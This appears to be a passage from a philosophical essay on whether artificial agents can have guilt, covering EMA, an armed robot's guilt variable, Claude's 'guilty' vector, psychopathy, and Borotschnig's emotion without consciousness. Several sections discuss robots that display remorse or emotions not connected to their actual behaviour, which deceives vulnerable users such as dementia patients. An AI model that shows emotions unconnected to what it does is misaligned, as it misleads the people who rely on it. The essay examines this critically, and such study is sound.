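The driver's guilt is about having looked at her phone while turning, and it presents this act as wrong. Of the guilt states that researchers have built, EMA's comes closest to this. It is about a particular outcome that the agent caused, but the program has nothing like OCC's standards, which would represent the act as wrong.

The armed robot keeps only a running total, and for agents in the repeated games a defection is just a move with certain payoffs.

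In the guilt-message design, the object of the guilt is in the text, not in the cortisol variable. Cortisol registers a tap, and the message mentions guilt and a mistake without specifying the mistake. The model may be able to infer the mistake from the rest of its input, and the version with stored memories states it explicitly.

Claude's "guilty" vector can be active because a character in a story is guilty, and it may not represent guilt specifically. *Functional Emotion Without Character* lists seven kinds of dimension that a system needs to tell emotions apart, and gives a pair of emotions that each one separates. Shame and guilt differ in whether the self or the act is at issue, and a representation without this dimension could not distinguish them. The "guilty" vector makes both "guilt" and "shame" more likely as the next word, so it may not capture that guilt is about an act.

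Compassion has to be about someone else's plight. Yoshida and Man's fully empathic agent observes its partner's energy, but it is driven by the sum of its own hunger and half its partner's, and that sum doesn't show how much of the hunger is the partner's.

### Fit

Suppose soldiers report that the helicopter's bomb killed two civilians, then call back to say that the two had died an hour before the bombing. The helicopter's guilt would not change, because the total can't fall during a mission. In EMA, correcting the record would remove the guilt. Cortisol falls by one every turn regardless of what the agent learns, so it would match the facts only by chance.

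It's harder to say whether guilt should also fall after repair. Paying for the bicycle doesn't make looking at the phone any less wrong, so one could argue that guilt fits the driver's act forever, and that a design whose guilt total never falls handles repair correctly. But people who think she should stop feeling guilty once the cyclist has forgiven her don't usually think her act has become acceptable. They seem to think that guilt also depends on the relationship between the two of them. On either view, guilt should fall when it turns out that the agent did nothing wrong.

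In the designs that let an agent relieve its guilt, the agent doesn't have to repair the harm. In Pereira and Han's first model, it takes a penalty similar to a fine, and in EMA, shifting the blame works as well as undoing the harm.

It is also unclear what would make a machine's emotion correct. *Functional Emotion Without Character* borrows four conditions that the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for treating a language model's internal state as a belief. One is accuracy, which researchers can test by comparing the supposed belief with the facts. The paper argues that emotion representations have no direct counterpart to accuracy, only appropriateness, which takes a moral standard to judge.

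That is true of the final verdict on guilt, but much of it depends on plain facts, such as whether the agent did it and whether anyone got hurt. Researchers could let a model overwrite a colleague's file, then tell it that the file was a spare copy, and see whether the "guilty" reading falls. Anthropic's messages about Tylenol tested fear in a similar way, but nobody seems to have published such a test for guilt.

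Jones's argument about hypnotised subjects suggests a harder test. A researcher could strengthen the "guilty" vector while a model reviews harmless edits it has made, wait for it to confess to something, and then tell it that she strengthened the vector. If the confession responded to reasons, the model would take it back.

### Concern

None of the designs clearly responds to a victim for the victim's sake. The armed robot counts deaths but has no way to take input from the injured. Language-model agents that felt "guilty" about taking a hospital's electricity gave some of it to each other. Yoshida and Man's agents do feed a hungry partner, but they would do better by not looking at the partner if they had that option.

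In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that no algorithm can do better. Véliz calls this position Humean because it holds that beliefs can't move anyone to act morally without sentiments. In one example, a robot offers to carry a woman's heavy shopping. Véliz says her difficulty is only an instruction to the robot, not a reason, because the robot has no desire to relieve her and no idea what aching arms feel like. On this view, the values of a machine that feels nothing are at most items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights.

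Véliz writes that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and that one can only program it. This accurately describes the armed robot's weights of 1, 50 and 25 but fits language models less well. A user can often get a language model to change its plan by pointing out that the plan would hurt someone. This doesn't prove that the model has reasons in Véliz's sense, because it may be responding to the wording and not to the strength of the argument. Still, the difference between a reason and an instruction is no longer obvious from the outside.

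Véliz also worries about proxies. A programmer who wants a robot not to cause suffering might tell it to avoid making people frown or cry, but the robot would still be pursuing that proxy however many exceptions she added. Yoshida and Man's agents have a simple form of this problem, because even a meaningless reading of the partner's expression led some of them to keep the partner fed.

In *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, DeBaets (2014) is more hopeful. DeBaets thinks that a moral agent needs a body, the ability to learn, empathy and an orientation towards the good, and that engineers can probably build all of these without settling whether the machine is conscious. Empathy here means recognising that others have thoughts and needs, and giving those needs moral weight. A robot might detect stress in someone's voice or posture, and it would have to distinguish a toddler from a magazine rack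 before rushing to help.

Most of what DeBaets requires is cognitive empathy, but DeBaets says that the machine must also desire to be moral, and Véliz denies that an algorithm can have such a desire. DeBaets expects designers to put this desire into the machine's basic programming and let it develop through practice, but that doesn't explain how a programmed goal would become a desire.

*Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy* (2023) appeals to sentimentalism directly. It recommends empathy as a way to bring a machine's decisions closer to the ones people would make, and argues that machines probably won't get beyond algorithmic reasoning unless they understand what others feel. That understanding may well be necessary, but a machine can have it without caring about others. Yoshida and Man's cognitive agent, for example, could observe that its partner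 was hungry and let it starve.

Winfield's robot, which acts to keep a person out of a ditch, probably comes closest to concern. But this is a very narrow kind of regard, because the robot has no other goal for the person.

### Motivation

Restraint is the easiest effect to build, but only the guilt messages clearly changed an agent's choices, and a plain reminder might have worked just as well. The armed robot loses its weapons but remains just as inclined to attack, and in the games, agents reform for reasons other than the penalty.

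Fewer of the designs attempt repair. EMA can plan to undo the harm, and in some game models the offender compensates its partner. De Melo's virtual human only displayed remorse, and there seems to be no published evidence that Claude's "guilty" vector produces either restraint or repair.

### What each kind of sentimentalist would accept

The causal claim is the least demanding. A machine would resemble people in this respect if an internal state drove its moral judgments. Most of the designs don't do this, because the armed robot's guilt affects its weapons rather than its moral judgments, and the games contain no moral judgments. In EMA, the emotion mostly follows from a judgment about who caused what, instead of driving that judgment.

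Language models come closer to satisfying the causal claim that emotions drive moral judgments. Saim and Jiang found that adding an emotion to a story could reverse some models' verdicts, though the emotion belonged to a character, not the model. Strengthening the "guilty" vector while a model judges other people's acts would be a more direct test. But satisfying the causal claim is no reason to trust a machine, because a state that drives judgments can also make them worse, as when remorse made the same act seem more acceptable.

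The constitution claim is more demanding. The version in Prinz's *The emotional basis of moral judgments* (2006) requires a disposition to feel guilt at one's own wrongs and anger at other people's, so a machine built only to feel guilty has half of it at best. EMA has rules for both emotions, but it has no disapproval of theft that could produce guilt when the agent steals and anger when someone else does.

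Neosentimentalism requires an agent that can consider whether guilt is merited. None of the guilt states in the table involves this. EMA labels the robot guilty for unplugging the router to run the oxygen machine, and has no later step for deciding that the guilt is unmerited. A language model can consider the question if someone puts it in words, without needing a cortisol variable. On this view, designers may have worked on the wrong part of the machine.

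The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno thinks emotions are still necessary. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, reports Rodogno's argument that using the concept "morally wrong" correctly requires mastery of when certain emotions are appropriate, and that moral emotions give people a grasp of morality they couldn't get otherwise. Rodogno compares an agent without them to a blind woman who has a device that identifies the colour of whatever she touches. She can draw most of the conclusions about colours that sighted people can, but he thinks she can't grasp how colours are connected with moods, because the connections depend on what the colours look like.

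Semler thinks this sets the standard too high. It would be odd to say the woman has no concept of red just because she can't draw a few conclusions, and she could also learn that blue calms people, and why. Similarly, an agent could learn from examples and testimony which acts are wrong. Semler points out that language models can already distinguish moral violations from breaches of convention by learning statistical patterns, though Semler doesn't consider them moral agents.

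Semler seems right about ordinary cases. Someone who has never been jealous can usually tell whether a friend's jealousy is justified. Semler's view is more doubtful in unsettled cases such as Agamemnon's, where philosophers test their theories partly against what they would feel in his place. A machine without emotions would have to extrapolate from people's reactions, and those reactions conflict.

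*The heart of an AI* uses a similar comparison to argue, from Hume and Smith, that machines without sympathy can't develop a moral sense. It describes a researcher who has studied pigeons for years and can predict where they will fly, but can't navigate by the Earth's magnetic field because he lacks their sense of it. An AI might likewise predict moral verdicts without having the moral sense behind them. But the researcher could buy a compass and might then get home as reliably as a pigeon, though by a different method.

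A Strawsonian would judge these designs by how they respond to complaints. The cyclist wants the driver to understand that she hurt him and owed him more care. If a van really did throw him into her path, she should also be able to say so. The armed robot receives complaints only from its own side and apparently can't dispute them, so an unfair complaint raises its guilt as much as a fair one. Cogley's robot does better in principle because blame triggers its guilt, but its designers would have to let it reject blame it didn't deserve. Language models can read a complaint and dispute it, but it is unknown whether any guilt-like state plays a part when they do.

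Some philosophers would extend reactive attitudes to machines more readily. Strawson contrasted the participant stance, in which attitudes such as resentment and gratitude are appropriate, with the objective stance, in which they are not. The Blog of the APA's *Rage Against the Machine* (2023) applies this contrast to people's anger at machines. It questions whether such anger is always really aimed at the designers, and whether anger at the machine itself is irrational. Antill (2024), in *Robots and reactive attitudes*, argues that a functionally sophisticated AI could be an appropriate object of attitudes like love, and so of moral concern, even if it isn't conscious.

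Antill could be right that people may appropriately love a machine, but it might still make no sense to resent one. Love is a convenient example because people can love someone who can't understand a complaint, such as a newborn baby, whereas resentment requires a target who can.

### Whose norms are they?

In most of these designs, a person decided in advance what would count as wrong. Arkin and colleagues chose the weights for the helicopter's guilt, and Mohammadi and Yavari marked one action as forbidden. A critic could say that the programmers did all the evaluating and the machine only carries out the calculations they specified.

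Gudmunsen (2023) makes a careful version of this objection in *Artificial Moral Agency*. Gudmunsen accepts that an artificial system could respond to moral reasons without being conscious. But many such systems would rely on moral deference, taking someone else's word for what is right. Gudmunsen argues that these systems are therefore not responsible for what they do, and that designed systems generally lack the necessary autonomy, though some kinds of design might provide it.

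People learn guilt from others too. A girl whose parents taught her that working on Sundays is wrong will feel guilty when she does it. In *The Aristotelian Robot*, Mendieta and Wagner (2024) argue that humans learn to be moral from other people rather than being born moral, and that morality involves feeling before reason. They think robots should develop similarly, as Balkenius and colleagues also proposed.

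The comparison with upbringing shows that norms can be one's own even if they came from someone else. But the girl can grow up and ask what is wrong with working on Sundays. If she decides that nothing is, she may still feel a twinge of guilt for years, but she will regard the guilt as a mistake. The helicopter, by contrast, can't decide that 25 is too much guilt for a damaged building. The important difference seems to be whether an agent can criticise the norms it started with. Cogley's robot could revise its evaluations when people blamed it, but if it accepted every complaint, it would only be deferring to more people.

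Language models are better placed than the helicopter because they learn from writing in which people disagree about right and wrong, and they can state the case against a norm as well as for it. But their developers then train them towards particular answers, with far more control than parents usually have over a child. When parents have that much control, people call it indoctrination and doubt that the child's convictions are her own.

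Sentimentalists disagree about how much the source of a norm matters. For Prinz, the bad is whatever causes disapproval in a community of people who make moral judgments. If he is right, a machine that takes its norms from the community gets them from the only place they exist. Kauppinen, in *A Sentimentalist Solution to the Moral Attitude Problem*, defends a "historical sentimentalism" that traces moral attitudes to impartial sympathy. On that view, a number that functions like guilt could still fail to be a moral attitude because a programmer chose it arbitrarily. But Kauppinen has to allow that people don't always reach their moral judgments through sympathy. If a person can adopt a moral attitude from others who did sympathise, perhaps a model trained on their writing can too.

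Gudmunsen prefers to let artificial agents evolve. The agents in the repeated games don't qualify, because researchers wrote the strategies and evolution only changed how common each one was. Gudmunsen would welcome agents with values unlike ours, since they could help people notice human biases, but a hospital would have good reason to prefer a robot that learned its norms from the nurses.

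## Whether a functional emotion is an emotion or a simulation of one

Four of the five requirements concern what an emotion is about and what it does. The fifth is feeling, and nobody knows how to check a machine for it. Arkin and colleagues disclaimed any inner sense of guilt in their robot, and Sofroniew and colleagues left open whether Claude experiences anything. Even if a machine's guilt met the other four requirements, many people would still say that the machine only simulated guilt.

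### Storms, sums and autopilots

A computer can simulate a storm well enough to forecast where rain will fall, but the simulation doesn't make anything wet. The philosopher John Searle used this example in 1980 to argue that a program that simulates understanding need not understand anything.

A simulated calculation, however, is a calculation. If a laptop simulates a pocket calculator adding 17 and 25, the answer is 42, and a shopkeeper can put it on a bill. Simulating a process means representing its stages, while realising it means going through them. A computer can simulate a storm without realising one because a storm consists of moving air and water. But simulating a sum also realises it, because adding only requires getting from the right inputs to the right output by suitable steps.

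An autopilot in a flight simulator is a mixed case. The simulated aircraft isn't flying, just as a simulated storm isn't a storm. But the autopilot is a real autopilot, just as a simulated sum is a real sum, because it does the same work as one in a real aircraft and could fly that aircraft if an engineer connected it to the controls.

EMA can fall on either side of this line, depending on how it is used. When Marsella and Gratch used it to reproduce an actor's reaction to a pigeon, the program represented her fear, but that is no reason to think the computer was afraid. If the same rules controlled a care robot, the pattern labelled "guilt" would help determine what the robot actually did about a patient's pain, such as fetching a painkiller. Arkin and Ulam's variable doesn't simulate human guilt, since it isn't meant to predict what a guilty person would do. A better objection is that it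 realises something much simpler than guilt.

A machine can really carry out the restraint and repair that guilt produces, just as an autopilot really flies a plane. But the unpleasantness of guilt may be more like rain, which a computer can simulate without getting anything wet. These comparisons can't settle whether a machine could feel guilt, because people disagree about which one applies to feeling. Some think that feeling depends on how a system is organised, as adding does, and others think it depends on what the system is made of, as a storm does.

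In *Can machines have emotions?*, Vaidya (2024) distinguishes three aspects of an emotion: how it feels, what happens in the body, and the attitude or judgment it involves. The usual argument against machine emotions is that emotions require feeling and machines can't feel. Vaidya calls this argument naive because its first premise presupposes that feeling is essential, when philosophers have long disputed which of the three aspects is.

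### If the causal role is enough

Functionalists like Pereira define guilt by its role. For example, guilt might arise when someone learns they have wronged another person and end when they learn they were innocent. It also produces an apology when combined with a wish to keep a friend, and an attempt at repair when combined with a belief that the damage is reparable. On this view, whatever plays the whole role in a system is that system's guilt.

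One argument for functionalism is that people readily attribute pain to octopuses, whose nervous systems differ greatly from ours. In another, surgeons replace the driver's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. Vaidya thinks chips in a person's brain would not seem to prevent emotions unless one specifically blocked them. The driver would still remember the collision and apologise for it, and it's hard to say which chip would end her guilt. If the feeling faded during the operations, as a critic could answer, she would sincerely report a feeling she no longer had, even though she reasoned as well as ever.

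The best-known objection comes from Ned Block, who imagined the population of China simulating a brain, with people acting as neurons. If organisation is all that matters, this arrangement could feel guilty, which most people find absurd. It's unclear how much weight this reaction deserves. An observer small enough to walk among a person's neurons might find it just as absurd that the person could feel guilty. Goldenberg and Gross, who criticised Anthropic's use of the word "functional", accept that a crowd can be afraid.

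Functionalism is a stricter test of machine emotion than it sounds. The armed robot's guilt variable has only a few of the right causes and one of the right effects, so a functionalist has no reason to call it guilt. Nobody yet knows whether Claude's "guilty" representation plays the whole role of guilt. If it does, a functionalist would see no further question about whether the guilt is real.

### If the body is essential

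William James argued in 1884 that bodily changes follow directly from perceiving whatever provokes an emotion, and that "our feeling of the same changes as they occur is the emotion". On this view, a person who sees something frightening trembles and then feels afraid, which reverses the common-sense order.

In his main argument, he asks the reader to imagine a strong emotion and then take away every bodily sensation. Without the sick stomach and the tight chest, the driver's guilt seems to be only the thought that she did something wrong. Most people would say she knows she is guilty, but would hesitate to say she feels guilty.

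Damasio's modern version separates an emotion, which is a set of changes in the body and brain, from the feeling of those changes. He also thinks the brain can sometimes produce the pattern that bodily changes would have caused, without those changes happening. But he ties this pattern to a brain that maps and regulates a living body, so his theory gives little support to a designer who hopes to build only the pattern. This is also why he and Man wanted robots with bodies that could fail.

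Neither the guilt variable nor the "guilty" vector counts as an emotion on these theories, because neither registers changes in a body. Training a language model on descriptions of bodily feelings, such as a churning stomach, does not give it a body.

Bodily theories fit guilt less well than they fit fear, though. James limited his account to emotions with a distinct bodily expression, and guilt has no characteristic facial expression or posture, so he may not have been describing guilt. Some evidence also suggests that the body matters less than he thought. Many people with spinal cord injuries, who get much less feedback from their bodies, still report intense emotions. They do have sensations from the face and some internal organs, so this evidence isn't conclusive, but it makes it harder to argue that guilt is only a feeling of bodily changes.

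### If the judgment is essential

On a judgment theory, the driver's state is guilt because of what she thinks about the collision. Her stomach might have felt much the same if she had eaten bad fish. Martha Nussbaum, the best-known defender of this view, holds that emotions are judgments that give great importance to things a person doesn't fully control. Someone's grief might feel like an ache one day and numbness the next, but it remains grief because she still judges that she has lost someone who mattered enormously to her. Nussbaum also points to emotions that people don't feel most of the time, such as a fear of death that shows mainly in what a person avoids.

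Vaidya makes the narrower claim that a machine could be angry but couldn't be in a rage. He thinks the essential part of anger is a judgment, whereas rage requires a particular feeling. His argument appeals to people's ability to regulate their emotions. Suppose a woman learns that a colleague has taken the credit for her work. She breathes slowly until her heart stops pounding, then writes a measured complaint. It seems natural to say that she is still angry, even though the rage has gone.

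Guilt may divide in the same way. The driver's nausea at the roadside is like rage, while the guilt that leads her to pay for the bicycle a week later is more like the calm anger behind the complaint. If so, a machine might be capable of the second kind of guilt without the first.

The armed robot's variable involves no judgment, so it fails here too. A language model looks more promising because it can write that it was wrong to overwrite a colleague's file. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the possibility of emotional life in language models, using the same account of emotions as Nussbaum. Vaidya sets a higher standard, on which it also matters whether the machine has general intelligence and access consciousness, roughly meaning that information is available to it for reasoning and guiding its actions.

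The "guilty" vector isn't itself a judgment, because a model, like a person, can represent guilt without judging that it has done anything wrong.

Nussbaum's theory adds another obstacle, because she treats emotions as judgments about a person's own flourishing. A robot could correctly judge that a patient's pain was bad, but on her view this would not be an emotion unless the patient's welfare affected how well the robot's own life went. Her theory doesn't require bodily feelings, but it still seems to require a life that can go well or badly.

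It also has trouble with people whose emotions and judgments conflict. The girl who grew up to reject her parents' rule about Sundays may still feel a twinge of guilt when she breaks it. If guilt is a judgment, she must still believe on some level that breaking it is wrong, which may be true of some people but doesn't convincingly describe everyone in her position. Other people judge that they have done wrong and don't care. So guilt seems to require more than the judgment, perhaps a feeling or a readiness to act.

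### The argument from psychopathy

A popular argument against unfeeling machines compares them to psychopaths, who can judge that an act is wrong and not care. The argument is that psychopaths can reason but seem morally impaired because they lack guilt and empathy, so a machine that reasoned without feeling would be impaired too. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh warns in *Are emotional robots deceptive?* (2015) that robots that only followed rules might be dangerous and "psychopathic".

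The diagnosis makes this argument hard to assess. Lack of remorse and lack of empathy are two of the 20 items on the checklist that researchers normally use. Others include lying, impulsiveness and juvenile delinquency, so people with high scores can be expected to behave badly, and their behaviour could have several causes.

The studies Nichols cites on moral and conventional rules go back to James Blair's 1995 comparison of ten psychopaths with ten other inmates. Blair expected the psychopaths to treat moral rules as conventions, for example by saying that hitting someone would be fine if the authorities allowed it. Instead, they treated conventions as moral rules, saying that harmless rule-breaking would be wrong even if the authorities allowed it. Blair suggested that they may have wanted to show that they had learned the rules.

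In 2012 Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl designed a test in which prisoners could not do well by calling every act wrong. They gave 109 prisoners a list of acts, told them how many were moral wrongs, and asked them to pick those out. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict their performance, but IQ and some components of the psychopathy score did. Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser had reported in 2010 that psychopaths' judgments about moral dilemmas followed the same pattern as those of other offenders and of healthy people.

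Psychopaths can apparently draw moral distinctions, or at least know which ones other people draw. The studies can't easily separate these abilities, since a prisoner could pass by predicting the majority's opinion. A language model's success at the same task raises the same doubt. But the studies still weaken the claim that moral judgment is impossible without normal guilt and empathy. Psychopaths more clearly lack the tendency to act on moral judgments than the ability to make them.

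That tendency could be missing because the feeling is missing, or because the feeling lacks one of its usual effects. Two lines of research favour the second possibility. Joseph Newman and colleagues found that psychopathic prisoners were worse than others at learning to avoid losses while also pursuing rewards, but did about as well when they only had to avoid losses. This looks like a problem with attention. Harma Meffert and colleagues showed psychopathic offenders films of hands caressing or hurting each other. Brain areas involved in the viewers' own actions and sensations responded less than in other people, but the gap shrank considerably when the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the films felt. The offenders seem to have had some capacity for empathy that they didn't use spontaneously.

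If a psychopath's impairment is that harm to others doesn't attract his attention or change what he does next, then a machine whose attention and choices responded to harm would not share it, whether or not the machine felt anything. The evidence doesn't prove that this is the impairment, because in psychopaths weak feelings and poor functioning occur together. Separating them would require finding a person who felt no guilt but reliably did everything guilt leads people to do. Nobody has clearly identified such a person, perhaps because guilt in people works by being felt.

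In 2002, Jeanette Kennett argued that many autistic people have difficulty with empathy but are highly conscientious, and concluded that moral agency depends more on concern for reasons than on empathy. But people who have difficulty reading others' feelings may still care when others are hurt, and many autistic people care a great deal. Her example therefore supports the view that a moral agent can lack some cognitive empathy, but it doesn't show whether one can lack feeling.

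Véliz holds that moral agency requires sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, because nobody who has never felt pain can understand what it means to hurt someone. The example of psychopaths can't settle whether this is true, since they feel pleasure and pain.

### Whether appearing to feel is enough

When a man apologises to a friend for missing her wedding, she judges whether he feels guilty by his face, his voice and what he does afterwards. Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, approaches the moral standing of artificial agents through such appearances. He grants that current robots have no feelings or consciousness, and doubts that anyone could establish whether a future robot had them. But because human morality relies on appearances too, he thinks robots that learned to appear emotional might take part in moral life as "quasi-moral"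 agents. Demanding proof of consciousness from robots would be unfair, since philosophers haven't agreed on how to justify the belief that other people are conscious.

This proposal fits awkwardly with the warning about psychopathic robots. Superficial charm is also on the psychopathy checklist, and an offender who can weep convincingly at a parole hearing is more dangerous than one who can't. Adding the appearance of remorse to a robot that only follows rules could make it more like a psychopath. Coeckelbergh could answer that he means an appearance of guilt that the robot keeps up in everything it does. That would be much better, but such a robot would also have most of guilt's function.

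Robert and Linda Sparrow object that emotional robots deceive people. They argued in 2006 that people who feel loved or cared for by a robot usually do so because they believe it has properties it lacks. They added that "we have a duty to see the world as it is."

Coeckelbergh divides the charge into three claims and answers each:

- The first is that the robots intend to deceive. He replies that they have no intentions, and that their designers mostly want people to communicate with them easily. Nobody minds when a film-maker shows small children a talking rabbit.
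- The second is that the emotions are unreal. If this means that they are artificial, so are those of characters in films and games, and people enjoy them anyway. If it means that they don't express a true inner self, he doubts that human emotions do either. The idea of such a self is fairly recent in the West, and some Eastern traditions reject it.
- The third is that the robots pretend to be a kind of thing they are not. He replies that a robot can appear as a machine in a laboratory and as a companion at home, and that it isn't obvious why the first appearance should have priority.

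The reply about intentions is correct about robots but doesn't address the Sparrows' main concern, which was people's false beliefs. The film comparison works only for people who know what they are watching. An adult who cries over a cartoon rabbit doesn't rely on it to look after her, but a patient with dementia may rely on her robot to do so.

The third reply raises a deep question about reality and appearance, but the practical problem is simpler. If a robot shows remorse for bringing a painkiller late, the patient will expect it to be more careful tomorrow. If the display isn't connected to the software that schedules her medicine, just as the blushes of de Melo's virtual human weren't connected to its moves, she will be mistaken, whether in the laboratory or at home, and will find this out when the next painkiller is late.

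Coeckelbergh also accuses his opponents of paternalism, because they tell people who are happy with their robots that their happiness is an illusion. He has a point about a competent adult who knows how her robot works and likes it anyway. But he agrees with the Sparrows that using robots to reduce human contact in elderly care is a moral problem.

He suggests that people should want appropriate emotions rather than authentic ones, judged by standards that both people and robots learn in particular situations. For now, he advises designers who want people to trust their robots to avoid designs that seem deceptive. One way to follow this advice would be to let a robot express remorse only when the internal state that produces the expression also changes what the robot does.

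### Emotional control without consciousness

Another worry is that a robot with functional emotions might really feel something. In *Synthetic Emotions and Consciousness*, Borotschnig (2025) is concerned both that people will form relationships with machines that feel nothing and that they will fail to notice when a machine has begun to feel. The paper examines whether a machine could use emotions to control its behaviour without the features that major theories connect with access consciousness.

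Borotschnig describes a simple agent that moves through a crowd. It has one emotional channel for loneliness and another for feeling crowded. At each step it classifies its situation, for example as "moderately crowded", compares its needs for company and independence with their targets, and looks up similar past situations. It derives an emotion and a general policy, such as seeking or avoiding company, from its needs, and does the same from its memories. It then combines these results, turns them into a movement, judges how well the movement went and stores the episode.

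The suggestion that memory makes for a policy *π* is

*h*(*π*) = Σ *w*<sub>*j*</sub> *s*<sub>*j*</sub> *h*<sub>*j*</sub>(*π*),

where *w*<sub>*j*</sub> is the weight of past episode *j*, *s*<sub>*j*</sub> is how well it turned out, from −1 to 1, and *h*<sub>*j*</sub>(*π*) is how strongly the agent favoured the policy then. Take two past episodes, with invented numbers. In the first, with a weight of 0.7, the agent favoured seeking company at 0.8 and succeeded completely. In the second, with a weight of 0.3, it favoured seeking company at 0.6 and the result was −0.5. The suggestion is 0.7 × 1 × 0.8 + 0.3 × (−0.5) × 0.6 = 0.47, so memory favours seeking company again. The controller receives this number and a combined emotion, but no details of either episode. Borotschnig compares this to a hunch.

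The design is meant to exclude mimicry, such as a variable that someone has arbitrarily named "fear". By this standard, the armed robot's guilt variable isn't emotion-like, because the robot has no needs and no emotional memory. EMA would apparently fail too, since it doesn't look up similar past episodes, and this suggests the definition is too narrow.

Borotschnig then lists four things that the agent must not have. The last column of the table adds what guilt seems to need.

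| Excluded feature | Reason for excluding it | What guilt seems to need |
|---|---|---|
| A shared workspace whose contents many parts of the system can use for different purposes | Some theories identify access consciousness with this kind of broadcast | The fact that the agent did wrong, available for apologising, planning repair and judging later acts |
| Representations of its own internal states | Other theories hold that a state is conscious when the agent represents itself as being in it | Perhaps nothing, though asking whether one's guilt is fitting requires such a representation |
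| An autobiographical summary that links episodes | It could support a lasting model of the self | A memory that this same agent did the act |
| Learning that adjusts several modules together | It could create a hidden workspace | A lesson that may have to change both what the agent notices and how it evaluates acts |

The crowd agent has none of these features, provided its designers keep its parts suitably separate. It can even have a mood, which is a running average of its recent emotions, because this average stays inside the controller and doesn't become part of a life story. Borotschnig concludes that at least some emotion-like control is possible without access consciousness, as these theories describe it.

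This does not show that a system can have emotions without feeling them. Access consciousness concerns what information a system can use, and a system without it could perhaps still feel something. Borotschnig accepts that the four exclusions can't prove that a machine is not conscious, and claims only that they plausibly reduce the risk that it is. Theorists who define fear as a conscious feeling would say that the agent has no emotions.

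Language models are already outside this cautious region because they can use the text they write and reread as a workspace for almost any purpose. Mohammadi and Yavari's guilt messages move a model further outside it by giving it a representation of its own supposed state that affects what it does next. Borotschnig stresses that having the features this region excludes doesn't make a system conscious.

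Borotschnig says the separation might fail for guilt, shame and pride, since they seem to require an agent to think about itself. Dogs suggest how much of guilt might be possible without such thinking. Alexandra Horowitz found in 2009 that dogs showed more of a "guilty look" when their owners scolded them, whether or not the dogs had disobeyed. Borotschnig thinks the crowd agent could do something similar with small changes. An angry voice would make it uneasy, and it would learn that a submissive posture restores the bond. But a scolded dog looks just as guilty when it is innocent as when it has disobeyed, so this state lacks two requirements for guilt, apart from any feeling: it isn't about something the dog did, and it doesn't depend on whether the dog did anything wrong.
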